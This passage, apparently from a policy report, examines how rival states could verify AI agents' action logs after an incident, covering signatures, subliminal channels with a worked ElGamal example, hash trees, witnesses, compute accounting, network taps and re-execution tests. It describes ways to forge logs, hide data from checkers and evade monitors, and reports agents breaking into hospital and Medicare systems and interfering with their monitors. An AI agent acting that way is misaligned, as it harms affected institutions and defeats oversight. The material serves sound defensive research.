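A shared key does not help the third party either. Once both sides have the key, each could have produced any message that fits it, so a neutral judge cannot tell which one did. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, find the same weakness in modern shared-key codes, which they compare with digital signatures for the CTBTO's on-site inspectors. The codes are faster to compute than signatures, but a sender can later deny having sent the message.

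With public-key cryptography, the instrument signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. The host can have the public key in advance and read each message before letting it out, but cannot forge one. The monitor could still cheat, because it built the instrument and may have kept a copy of the secret key. With that copy, it could sign a recording of an explosion that never happened and accuse the host.

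In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons's solution was to combine two or more authentication channels. Each party supplies one and has to trust only that one. For example, a station might contain three sealed signing units, from the monitor, the host and a neutral country, and each unit would sign every reading. All the parties could read all the data, and forging a reading would require all of them to collude. If the host published its secret key to disown an embarrassing reading, the neutral country's signature would still authenticate it.

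An AI laboratory could record its agents' actions in the same way, with signing chips from the laboratory, a rival government and a neutral institute. Simmons called his scheme a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a working data-gathering system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. The scheme would not catch a laboratory that ran an agent on a machine with no recorder.

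### A signature can carry a hidden message

Even a host that reads every message may miss information hidden in the signature. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In ScienceBlogs' (2018) retelling, the Americans planned to keep moving 100 missiles among the silos so that a surprise attack could not target them. A sealed unit in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, using a Soviet-built cryptographic module.

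Simmons realised that the module could hide information about a missile's location in the code it attached to each answer. Ten hidden bits could identify one silo among a thousand. The National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, according to Simmons because of its cost. Some details may be wrong, since a reader of the ScienceBlogs post suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with a later missile, the MX.

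In the simplest version, the module secretly has two signing keys instead of one. Both produce messages that decrypt correctly under the host's public key, so the host sees nothing unusual. The accomplice checks which key the module used, and reads one as 0 and the other as 1.

Other signature schemes have room for much more, because the signer picks a fresh random number for every signature and can put a message there instead. Simmons's 1985 paper demonstrates this with a scheme by Taher ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number p and a base w. The signer has a secret number u and publishes k, the remainder when w^u is divided by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, takes x as the remainder of w^r, and finds a y for which

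m = u × x + r × y

where both sides need only leave the same remainder on division by p − 1. The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that w^m and k^x × x^y leave the same remainder on division by p. To send a hidden message, the signer uses it in place of r.

Real systems use enormous numbers, but the method is easier to follow with small ones. Let p be 23, w be 5 and u be 6, which makes k equal to 8. The signer wants to sign the number 13 and hide the number 7, so x is 17 and y is 3. A checker finds that 5^13 and 8^17 × 17^3 both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by p, and accepts the signature. An accomplice who knows that u is 6 computes 13 − 6 × 17, which is −89. Dividing −89 by 22 leaves a remainder of 21, and dividing 21 by y gives the hidden number, 7. To everyone else, the signature looks like any other, provided the hidden message looks random.

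A rival government's signing chip in a laboratory's data centre could leak secrets in this way. A common type of signature has room for about 256 hidden bits, or 32 bytes. If the chip signed each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July breach separately, it could leak about 563,000 bytes, as much text as a long novel. This would be enough for the laboratory's standing instructions to its model, but far too little for the weights of a large model. The laboratory could cut the leak to 32 bytes a day by requesting a single signature on each day's whole log. It could also send the chip only a hash of the log, so that the chip never receives anything worth leaking, or use a type of signature that allows only one valid signature for each message.

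### How IMS stations sign their data

The IMS has to satisfy many governments, each of which may suspect the country that runs a station. Two Sandia papers from 1996 recommended most of the present arrangement. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* called for public-key signatures at all critical stations. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* added tamper protection for the sensors, short-term storage of data at the station, and signatures on commands sent to the station. Without signed commands, someone could forge one that switches a sensor into calibration at a time that suits them.

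Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system works. A security token at the station generates a public and a private key, and the station sends only the public key to the CTBTO, which issues a certificate linking it to that station. The station signs its data in small blocks as it sends them. The IDC and national data centres check the signatures, and the IDC excludes data that fail the check from event detection. The equipment is in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any opening.

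Analysts compare each station's geophysical signals with those from the rest of the network, and Sandia treats this comparison as a second form of authentication. A host that had stolen its station's key would still have to make a forged recording agree with what its neighbours' stations recorded.

A signature identifies only a key, so outsiders also have to know which key belongs to which station. In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how an unnamed monitoring organisation, whose system closely resembles the CTBTO's, dealt with this. A team watches the station generate its keys, then sends the public key to headquarters in a message that the observers sign. Several officials must approve the key before the organisation certifies it. The designers had considered splitting a signing key mathematically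 among several holders, but they found no practical way to do this with the type of signature that member governments preferred, so they divided the work among people instead.

This made the system slow and laborious. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, only a quarter to a third of the sites were sending signed data. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, and those who didn't tended to find the burden excessive. An AI version would require a laboratory to let representatives of rival governments into its data centre to watch a chip generate a key, which the laboratory might find harder to accept than the cryptography.

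Signature methods also become less secure over time. The CTBTO adopted its first standard in 1999, but researchers later found weaknesses in its hash function, and its keys became too short to be safe. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine successfully tested a newer method in 2018. Many stations used signing hardware that cost more than 1,000 euros, and after the supplier stopped making it, the CTBTO added support for a 56-euro card. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still running courses to teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates. Laboratories that keep logs for years would similarly need to re-sign old records before the original signatures became easy to forge.

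Crawford and Chadwick's system also treats missing data as a warning. This works because a seismometer produces a steady stream of data, whereas an AI agent acts at irregular intervals, so a missing action leaves no obvious gap. The agent's recorder could send a signed "still running" message every minute, which would reveal if someone had switched it off but not if it had skipped an action.

### Chains and trees of hashes

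An operator that signs each log entry separately can delete one without affecting the others. A hash chain prevents this by linking the entries. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, each entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, computed from the rest of the entry. If someone alters entry 9,000, its contents no longer match its hash. If they also replace the hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 9,001. A checker who recomputes the chain from the beginning finds the first break.

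An operator with full control of the log could alter an entry, recompute every hash from there onwards and produce a false chain with no breaks. An outsider can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash that the operator handed over earlier, so *aiAuthZ* lets operators deposit the latest hash somewhere they cannot alter it. The system can also make an old entry's sensitive contents unreadable without breaking the chain, so an operator could obey a law that requires erasing personal data and still show which decisions the system made.

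*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a prototype for sealing records of AI agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, which predates such agents. Schneier and Kelsey later designed a log for machines that an attacker might take over. The machine changes its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot undetectably rewrite entries made before the break-in. In the July breach, such a log could have protected the record of how agents gained control of a system, but not the record of what they did afterwards.

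A chain is a slow way to prove that a log contains a particular entry, because the checker has to work through every later entry to reach the latest hash. A Merkle tree is much faster. Suppose the laboratory wants to show the health ministry one action from a log of 17,600 without revealing the rest. Its software hashes each action, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The first round leaves 8,800 hashes and the second leaves 4,400. When a round has an odd number, the last hash moves up alone. After 15 rounds a single hash remains, called the root. Fourteen rounds would be enough for only 16,384 actions.

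The laboratory has already given the ministry the root. It now hands over the action and the hash that was paired with it in each round. There are at most 15 of these hashes, each 32 bytes long, so the proof takes up no more than 480 bytes. The ministry hashes the action, joins the result with the first hash it received, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the root, the action was in the log when the laboratory handed the root over. The ministry learns nothing useful about the other 17,599 actions, provided the laboratory mixed random data into each one before hashing it.

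Doubling the number of actions adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agents' actions, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes.

Trees also help an outsider check that a log's keeper has only added entries to it. Suppose the ministry received one root on Monday and another on Tuesday. It can use a short list of hashes from the laboratory to recompute both roots and confirm that Tuesday's tree contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

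Certificate Transparency already uses this method across the internet. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by trusted companies. If one of these companies issued a false certificate for a bank, a criminal could use it to impersonate the bank's website. The certificates therefore go into public logs that anyone can check and nobody can edit without being detected, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* reports that billions of certificates are protected this way. An AI laboratory could publish only the roots and keep its agents' actions private.

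### Witnesses against two versions of a log

A dishonest laboratory could keep two logs. It could give the ministry the roots of a version that omits the hospital intrusion, and its own regulator the roots of the true version. Each log would pass every test, and nobody would notice unless the ministry and the regulator compared roots.

Outside witnesses can make that comparison routinely. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root it saw, checks that each new root extends it, and then signs the new one. Everyone else accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The witnesses see hashes and the size of the log but none of its contents, so a rival government could be a witness.

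The more signatures a root needs, the more witnesses a laboratory would have to corrupt to get two conflicting roots signed. If there are five witnesses and each root needs three signatures, two conflicting roots would need six, so at least one witness must have signed both, and a single corrupt witness might be enough. If each root needs four signatures, two would need eight, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. But then any two witnesses could block the log by refusing to sign, which a hostile government might do during a crisis. Rivals would need to agree in advance on what happens if witnesses stop signing.

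A public blockchain can do a similar job, because many unrelated computers keep copies of whatever people post there. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using one for selected records of agents' work but accepts that public logs or timestamping services could serve instead. It also cautions that if the operator controls an append-only log, others must still trust the operator.

### Prototypes for AI agents

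By late 2026 researchers had built several recorders of this type but had not agreed on a standard. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit records, but it does not include a way to disclose selected entries, and nobody had evaluated it.

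*Agent Flight Recorder* presents a prototype meant to fill these gaps. The prototype encrypts each entry's contents by default, lets the operator reveal entries one at a time, and posts hashes to a blockchain. The designers aimed to add less than a millisecond to each event, so that operators would have little reason to switch the recorder off. They explicitly did not try to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

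*NovaFabric* packs the record of a whole run into one signed file, using a format that software companies developed to show where their programs came from. It adds a timestamp from an outside service and enters the file in a Merkle tree. *Right to History* records at the operating-system level, beneath the agent's own software. These systems are meant mainly for organisations that want to audit their own agents or show their records to an auditor. Rival states would also have to agree on who supplies the recorder and who holds its keys.

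### Where to put the recorder

An operator can record an agent's actions in the software that runs the agent, on separate hardware, or where traffic leaves the operator's network. The affected party can record what reaches its own systems.

| Recording point | What it captures | Who could falsify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | Prompts, chain of thought, tool calls and results | The operator, and possibly the agent | Actions that bypass the software |
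| Separate hardware at the operator | Whatever the operator routes through it | The operator, if it controls the wiring or the keys | Anything routed around it |
| Network edge | Times, destinations and amounts of data | Whoever runs the equipment | Reasoning, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Affected party | Logins, commands and damage | The affected party, or an intruder with full privileges | Who ran the agent, and why |

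The operator's software captures the most but is the least trustworthy place to record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' logs. A log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28, while a hash chain over the log that the software kept about itself caught none, because the record was already wrong when the chain was applied. Agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them, which is another reason to keep the recorder and its keys out of their reach.

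Separate hardware protects the record from the agent but not from the operator, who decides what to connect to that hardware. Using several signers, as Simmons does, would not change this, because even three uncompromised chips can sign only the data that reaches them.

A recorder at the network edge is the closest equivalent to a neighbouring country's seismometer, especially if a carrier or a neutral organisation runs it. An agent has to send data through some external connection to reach a foreign hospital. But the recorder may not be able to identify which agent sent the data. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared store of software packages, so an edge recorder would probably have logged connections from the store and not from any particular run.

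The affected party can protect its log in the same way, by giving witnesses a root every few minutes. A hospital that did this could show that its technicians had not added an intruder's commands to the log a week after the attack, when the ministry decided to accuse someone. Both sides would so have a reason to use the same witnesses.

Rivals should require at least two recorders controlled by different parties, ideally one inside the laboratory and one run by a neutral organisation at the network edge. A laboratory that wanted to hide an intrusion would then have to falsify its own log before the next root went to the witnesses, and make that log agree with a record it could not edit.

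Like a simple commitment, signatures and witnesses show that nobody has since changed the record, but not that it was true or complete.

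## How can outsiders check that a log is complete and matches what ran?

Even if the laboratory in the hospital case signs its logs and witnesses in three countries hold the roots, it could still hide the intrusion in two ways. It could run the agent on machines with no recorder, or it could log false entries, such as a harmless transcript under the run number of the agent that broke in.

Researchers have studied both gaps mainly for treaties that would limit AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide a treaty verifier's job into four checks: that declared work ran as declared, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. An incident inquiry has to make all of these checks except the one for compliance, but on a much smaller scale.

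### Counting chips and their computing time

Compute accounting exposes a missing log entry as unexplained computing time, provided outsiders know how many chips a laboratory has and what each of them was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The laboratory keeps a register of its chips' work, verifiers test the register, and the laboratory then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

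Working out how long a job should have taken is harder. Chips often wait for data, and Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 240,000 chip-hours a day, and its declared work would take 96,000 chip-hours at peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, that work fills the whole day. If the laboratory's engineers secretly reach 50 percent, the work takes only 192,000 chip-hours and leaves 48,000 for undeclared work. But a verifier who assumes 50 percent to be safe would wrongly accuse an honest laboratory that reaches only 40 percent.

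Power meters and other sensors can narrow the estimate. To keep errors small, verifiers might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The method also has unsolved technical problems, such as predicting how much power a given job should draw.

Even good meters would help little in the hospital case. If the agent occupied eight chips for nine hours, it used 72 chip-hours, or 0.03 percent of the day's total. That is far smaller than the 1 to 2 percent by which the speed of Meta's whole system varied with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. Baker and colleagues want compute accounting to expose secret projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. It could do that, but it would miss an agent that spent one night in a hospital's network.

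### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

An agent that breaks into a distant hospital's systems must send data there, even if it uses little computing power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash the contents of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Taps on the cables copy the data, and a processor hashes it in small groups. The verifier receives and timestamps only the hashes, while the laboratory stores the data. Later the verifier can pick any hash and require the laboratory to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the laboratory has deleted or altered that data, it cannot produce a match.

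The design does not need a processor both sides trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the laboratory a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the laboratory can confirm that only hashes are leaving. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly cheap parts. Nobody has yet tested the complete design. The design works only if inspectors can make sure the data centre has no other connection to the outside.

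A laboratory could still hide data inside ordinary-looking model output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could go undetected in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Across 200,000 chips at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

A treaty against secret AI development would have to close that leak, but an incident inquiry can probably tolerate it, because an agent attacking a hospital sends ordinary commands to an ordinary server. The device hashes only the contents of messages, and it overwrites some connection details so that nobody can hide information in them. An incident recorder would also have to keep the time and destination of every connection.

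Baker and colleagues consider taps deeper inside the data centre, between servers or even between chips. These would reveal more about the computation, but a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so it could save only random samples. No one yet knows how to work out from such samples what program the chips were running.

### Chips that sign statements about their work

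In hardware attestation, the chip provides evidence of what ran. The manufacturer builds in a secret key and secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software can then sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model produced a given output from a given prompt. The chip can also keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so outsiders can detect missing ones by comparing the count with the number the laboratory hands over.

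This would address both gaps with little extra work for the laboratory, and parts of it already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related security features, and developers have released a limited open-source version of the certificates. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic.

However, the certificates are only as trustworthy as the chip. Individual researchers on small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI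 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A Chinese ministry would also have to trust a key that an American company had put into the chip.

### Re-running the logged work

Outsiders can also test whether a log entry is accurate by re-execution, which means running the same model on the same prompt and checking whether the output matches the log. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster of machines that the verifier supplies and secures. The laboratory would control what information leaves the cluster, to protect the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart call for work on such shared facilities to begin early, because rivals would find them hard to build.

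An honest laboratory can fail a simple version of this test, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests it is handling in the same batch.

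These differences are tiny, but a model picks each token by comparing scores, and a tiny difference can change the pick when two scores are almost tied. Once the re-run picks a different token, everything after it can change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always took its top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

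Mathematical proofs of correct execution remove the need to trust either side's machines, but they are far too slow. One system takes about 16 minutes to prove a single step of a fairly small model, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check. Researchers have therefore developed tests that need less computation and allow for rounding.

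TOPLOC compares activations, the temporary numbers inside the model. For every 32 tokens, the operator saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large ones least. The compressed record takes 258 bytes. The verifier runs the complete text through the model, which is much faster than generating it again, and compares the activations with the record. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in their power of two. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did. They set the limit at 38 such differences and had no false alarms or misses in their main tests, which covered changed models, prompts and numerical precision. They expect smaller prompt changes to be harder to catch, which could be a serious problem for an inquiry if even one important sentence is missing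 from the log.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to check their work, because it did not trust those machines. The project rewarded valid work and penalised work that failed the check. The strangers did not know which of their results the project would check.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching activations in TOPLOC show that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. A laboratory could write an innocent transcript by hand, run it through the real model and save the genuine activations. This weakness matters more in an inquiry than in a commercial dispute.

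Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tests how the model chose each token. Many systems add a random number to every candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the operator logs the seed that generated the random numbers, the verifier can reproduce them, and more than 98 percent of tokens then match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest total. A gap of 0.01 could come from rounding, but a gap of 3 probably means something else produced the token.

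The researchers measured how well the method detects cheating with false alarms limited to 1 percent of honest batches. Token-DiFR identified a heavily compressed copy of a model from 300 tokens of output, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one of the three models, Token-DiFR reliably detected the smallest changes when the operator's and verifier's equipment matched, but not when they used different chips. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to identify the compressed copy, but it also cannot show who wrote the text.

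These results concern companies that cheat consistently, for example by serving customers a cheaper model. A forged transcript might contain only one false sentence, which an average over thousands of tokens would hide. Investigators should look for short runs of tokens with large gaps, but nobody seems to have measured how often that would catch a forger.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and later asks the company to prove how it produced some of the answers. The proofs allow for rounding differences and do not depend on secure chips. The audit could show whether a company is running the model it advertises, but the auditor can test only requests it sent itself, so it could not investigate a past incident such as a hospital intrusion last month.

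### Removing the excuse of rounding

A laboratory that fails a test requiring only an approximate match can blame unusual rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that requiring an exact match can usually remove this excuse. In tests on unmodified software and Nvidia chips, runs under identical conditions gave results that were identical to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

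To reproduce a result exactly, the verifier needs the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. Most of these rarely change. The batch size does change, but recording it adds only one number per step. The verifier also needs the random seed to check how the model chose its tokens.

A verifier can check the work on different chips from those that ran it. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. The software matched the chip on all 71 million intermediate numbers compared from the attention calculations of a small Qwen model. A Chinese institute could therefore check an American laboratory's work without relying on an American AI chip. So far the software covers only Nvidia hardware and a simpler type of model than most leading laboratories use,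 and it cannot check training.

This makes exact re-execution the better method for rivals, provided the operator recorded the settings at the time. Approximate tests such as Token-DiFR remain useful when the records are incomplete or the operator used several kinds of equipment. Laboratories should log the batch size and the seed now, because they cannot recover these settings after an incident.

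### What a random sample can miss

Nobody can afford to re-run everything a large laboratory does, so verifiers would check a random sample. If a fraction p of the logged batches is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of finding at least one false batch is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 1 percent of the batches in a log are false, and a verifier re-runs 300 batches chosen at random. Each one has a 99 percent chance of being accurate, so the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 percent chance of catching the laboratory. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

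| False batches | Batches re-run | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% |

Sampling also takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could re-run 3,200 typical requests to a large model in a day. The same work would take at least ten times as many processors if they had to imitate another chip's rounding.

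The last row of the table is the hospital case. If the laboratory falsified one of a million batches, a verifier would have to re-run about 950,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the laboratory never logged the batch, re-running every logged batch would not reveal it. Random sampling therefore deters a laboratory that has to cheat often, but does little to deter one that only has to hide a single night.

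The hospital knows roughly when its database failed, so investigators can re-run every logged batch from those hours instead of a random sample. This should expose a false entry if the laboratory only rewrote the text. But the laboratory could also give its agent an innocent task the next day and log that run under the earlier time. That entry would pass every re-run because the computation was genuine. Only a hash given to witnesses that night, before the laboratory knew it had a reason to falsify the log, could rule this out.

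### Treaty schemes and incident inquiries

Baker and colleagues combine these techniques with human sources in a six-layer scheme. If fully built, each layer would check compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They designed the scheme for treaties, and the right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of its use in an incident inquiry.

| Layer | Purpose under a treaty | Use in an incident inquiry |
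|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Certify what every chip ran | Link an output to a model and prompt |
| Network taps | Compare data traffic with declared work | Show when data left, and test what the laboratory says they were |
| Power meters and other sensors | Find large amounts of undeclared work | Very little, since one agent uses too little power |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report hidden projects | Find someone who saw an alert or a deletion |
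| Staff interviews | Expose inconsistent stories | Establish what people knew that night |
| National intelligence | Look for violations without the other side's help | Provide leads, which rivals may be unable to check |

The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. Hundreds of people work on a leading model (OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors), and a large violation is hard to hide from all of them. A small group could more easily hide an incident that lasted one night. But in July the staff on call knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the breach, so an inquiry could have learned a lot from them.

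The two treaty studies broadly agree that the technology needs more research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research, but they think governments willing to admit inspectors could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology.

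A treaty verifier and an incident investigator also need different evidence. The verifier can often accept a yes or no from a sealed test, which both sides prefer because it reveals so little. An investigator who has to explain why an agent deleted a database needs to read at least part of the transcript. But the investigator starts with a date, a target and perhaps a stolen password, while the verifier has to search months of work without knowing whether anything is wrong.

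### Hidden data centres and open models

All these checks depend on investigators knowing where the agent ran. Scher and Thiergart would follow AI chips from the factory, because few companies make them and a secret data centre can be hard to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their working lives, with help from satellite images and whistleblowers.

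Such tracking might find a hidden cluster of thousands of chips, but it would probably not find a single server, which can be enough to run an agent. Baker and colleagues leave small users out of their scheme to avoid intruding on them.

Openly released weights make the problem worse. Re-execution could at best show that a particular open model produced a transcript, and the hospital would have only the commands that reached its servers. Even a certain match would not identify the operator, because anyone can run the weights.

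Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their machines or territory, and treating a failure to report as a possible sign of complicity. This is reasonable for a data centre with thousands of chips, but much less so for a rented server that its owner never inspects. An inquiry should therefore be able to conclude that the operator is unknown. Otherwise, a laboratory whose logs contain no evidence of a violation could be blamed because it was the only suspect anyone could examine.

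### Matching the affected party's logs

The affected party's logs are the best available check for a single missing entry, because they cover exactly the actions in dispute. Investigators can try to match each connection in the hospital's log to the record from the laboratory's network edge, and then to the tool call in the transcript that caused it. If the edge recorder shows a connection to the hospital at 02:16 and no transcript contains a matching call, the laboratory has to explain the gap, even if all its signatures are valid and every logged batch passes a re-run.

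Suppose the hospital recorded 400 commands from the intruding agent, and the laboratory's transcript contains 380 of them. The transcript is missing 5 percent of the commands the hospital recorded. Investigators should not assume the same rate elsewhere, because the hospital's records don't cover what the agent did before it arrived or on other people's machines.

A mismatch does not show which side is wrong. The hospital's technicians could have added the 20 extra commands, or another intruder could have been in the network on the same night. A network carrier's record can help, as can hashes the hospital gave to witnesses before it accused anyone. If the agent went through an outside machine, as in July, investigators also need that machine's logs to connect the two ends.

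## How quickly must events be timed, records frozen and rivals told?

Investigators can match the hospital's log with the laboratory's transcript only if their times are comparable and both records still exist when the two sides start talking. The hospital also has to know that the laboratory has a related transcript. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government for 84 days.

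### How far to trust a clock

A server keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A typical crystal is off by perhaps 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so an uncorrected clock can be nearly a minute wrong after a month.

Operators correct their servers by satellite or over a network. Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A receiver that picks up four of them can work out both its position and its own clock error, usually to well under a microsecond. A machine without a receiver can ask a time server, but the question and the answer both take time to travel. The usual method, the Network Time Protocol, therefore uses four times: when the machine sends its request (t₁), when the server receives it (t₂), when the server replies (t₃) and when the reply arrives (t₄). The machine estimates its error as

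offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Suppose the machine sends its request at 0 milliseconds by its own clock. The server receives it at 130 and replies at 131 by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at 61 by the machine's clock. The estimated offset is ((130 − 0) + (131 − 61)) / 2, so the machine's clock is about 100 milliseconds slow. The messages spent 60 milliseconds travelling, and the formula assumes that each took half of that. If one direction took nearly all of it, the estimate would be wrong by nearly 30 milliseconds.

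Because of these errors, two logs may not show which event came first. Suppose the hospital's clock is accurate to within 2 seconds and the laboratory's to within half a second. The hospital's log puts the database failure at 02:14:10.0, and the laboratory's transcript puts the agent's connection 1.5 seconds later, at 02:14:11.5. The failure happened between 02:14:08 and 02:14:12, and the connection between 02:14:11 and 02:14:12. The agent could have connected at 02:14:11.2 and the database could have failed at 02:14:11.8, so the logs don't rule out the agent as the cause. Investigators can be sure of the order only if the logged times differ by more than the sum of the two errors, here 2.5 seconds.

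Events in a single log are easier to order, because a clock that is steadily three minutes slow is slow for all of them. Investigators can correct a bad clock afterwards if two logs contain the same events. If a network carrier recorded three connections to the hospital, and the hospital's log lists each one three minutes earlier, the hospital's clock was probably three minutes slow. Seismologists use a similar method to correct clocks at many stations at once.

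Rivals may not trust each other's time signals. The United States runs the GPS satellites and China runs BeiDou, and anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam or imitate either signal locally. China has accused the United States of attacking the centre that generates China's standard time. A recorder could carry receivers for several systems and log any difference between the times they receive.

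EU financial rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world standard, but allow one second for trades that people make by voice. An incident log needs less precision than high-frequency trading. If every party kept its clocks within a tenth of a second of UTC, which ordinary network synchronisation can usually achieve, investigators could order any two events more than a fifth of a second apart.

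### Proving when a record existed

An operator with an accurate clock can still write down a false time, but a timestamping service can help prevent this. The operator sends the service a hash of the record, and the service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time it arrived. The record must have existed by then, although its contents may be older or invented. Rivals could have each record timestamped by one service in each country, so that both services would have to cheat to produce a false timestamp.

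A timestamp sets only the latest time the operator could have written the record. To set the earliest, the recorder can include a number that nobody could have predicted. Public randomness beacons supply such numbers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a new number every minute. If an entry contains the number from 02:14 and a service signed the entry's hash at 02:16, the operator must have completed the entry in those two minutes. This would expose a laboratory that had prepared a harmless transcript the day before to cover a planned intrusion.

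Hash chains put entries in order without a clock, since each entry contains the hash of the one before. They can also link two parties' logs. Suppose the hospital copies the laboratory's latest hash into its own log every minute. Everything the hash covers must be older than the hospital's next entry, even if both clocks are wrong. Events in the two logs that fall between copies remain unordered relative to each other. The chain also orders entries by when software wrote them, which may be later than the events they describe.

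### When to stop deleting

Most systems delete old records automatically, so evidence can be lost without anyone deciding to destroy it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The plane landed safely, and its cockpit voice recorder kept running. The recorder stored only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident before investigators could retrieve the sound.

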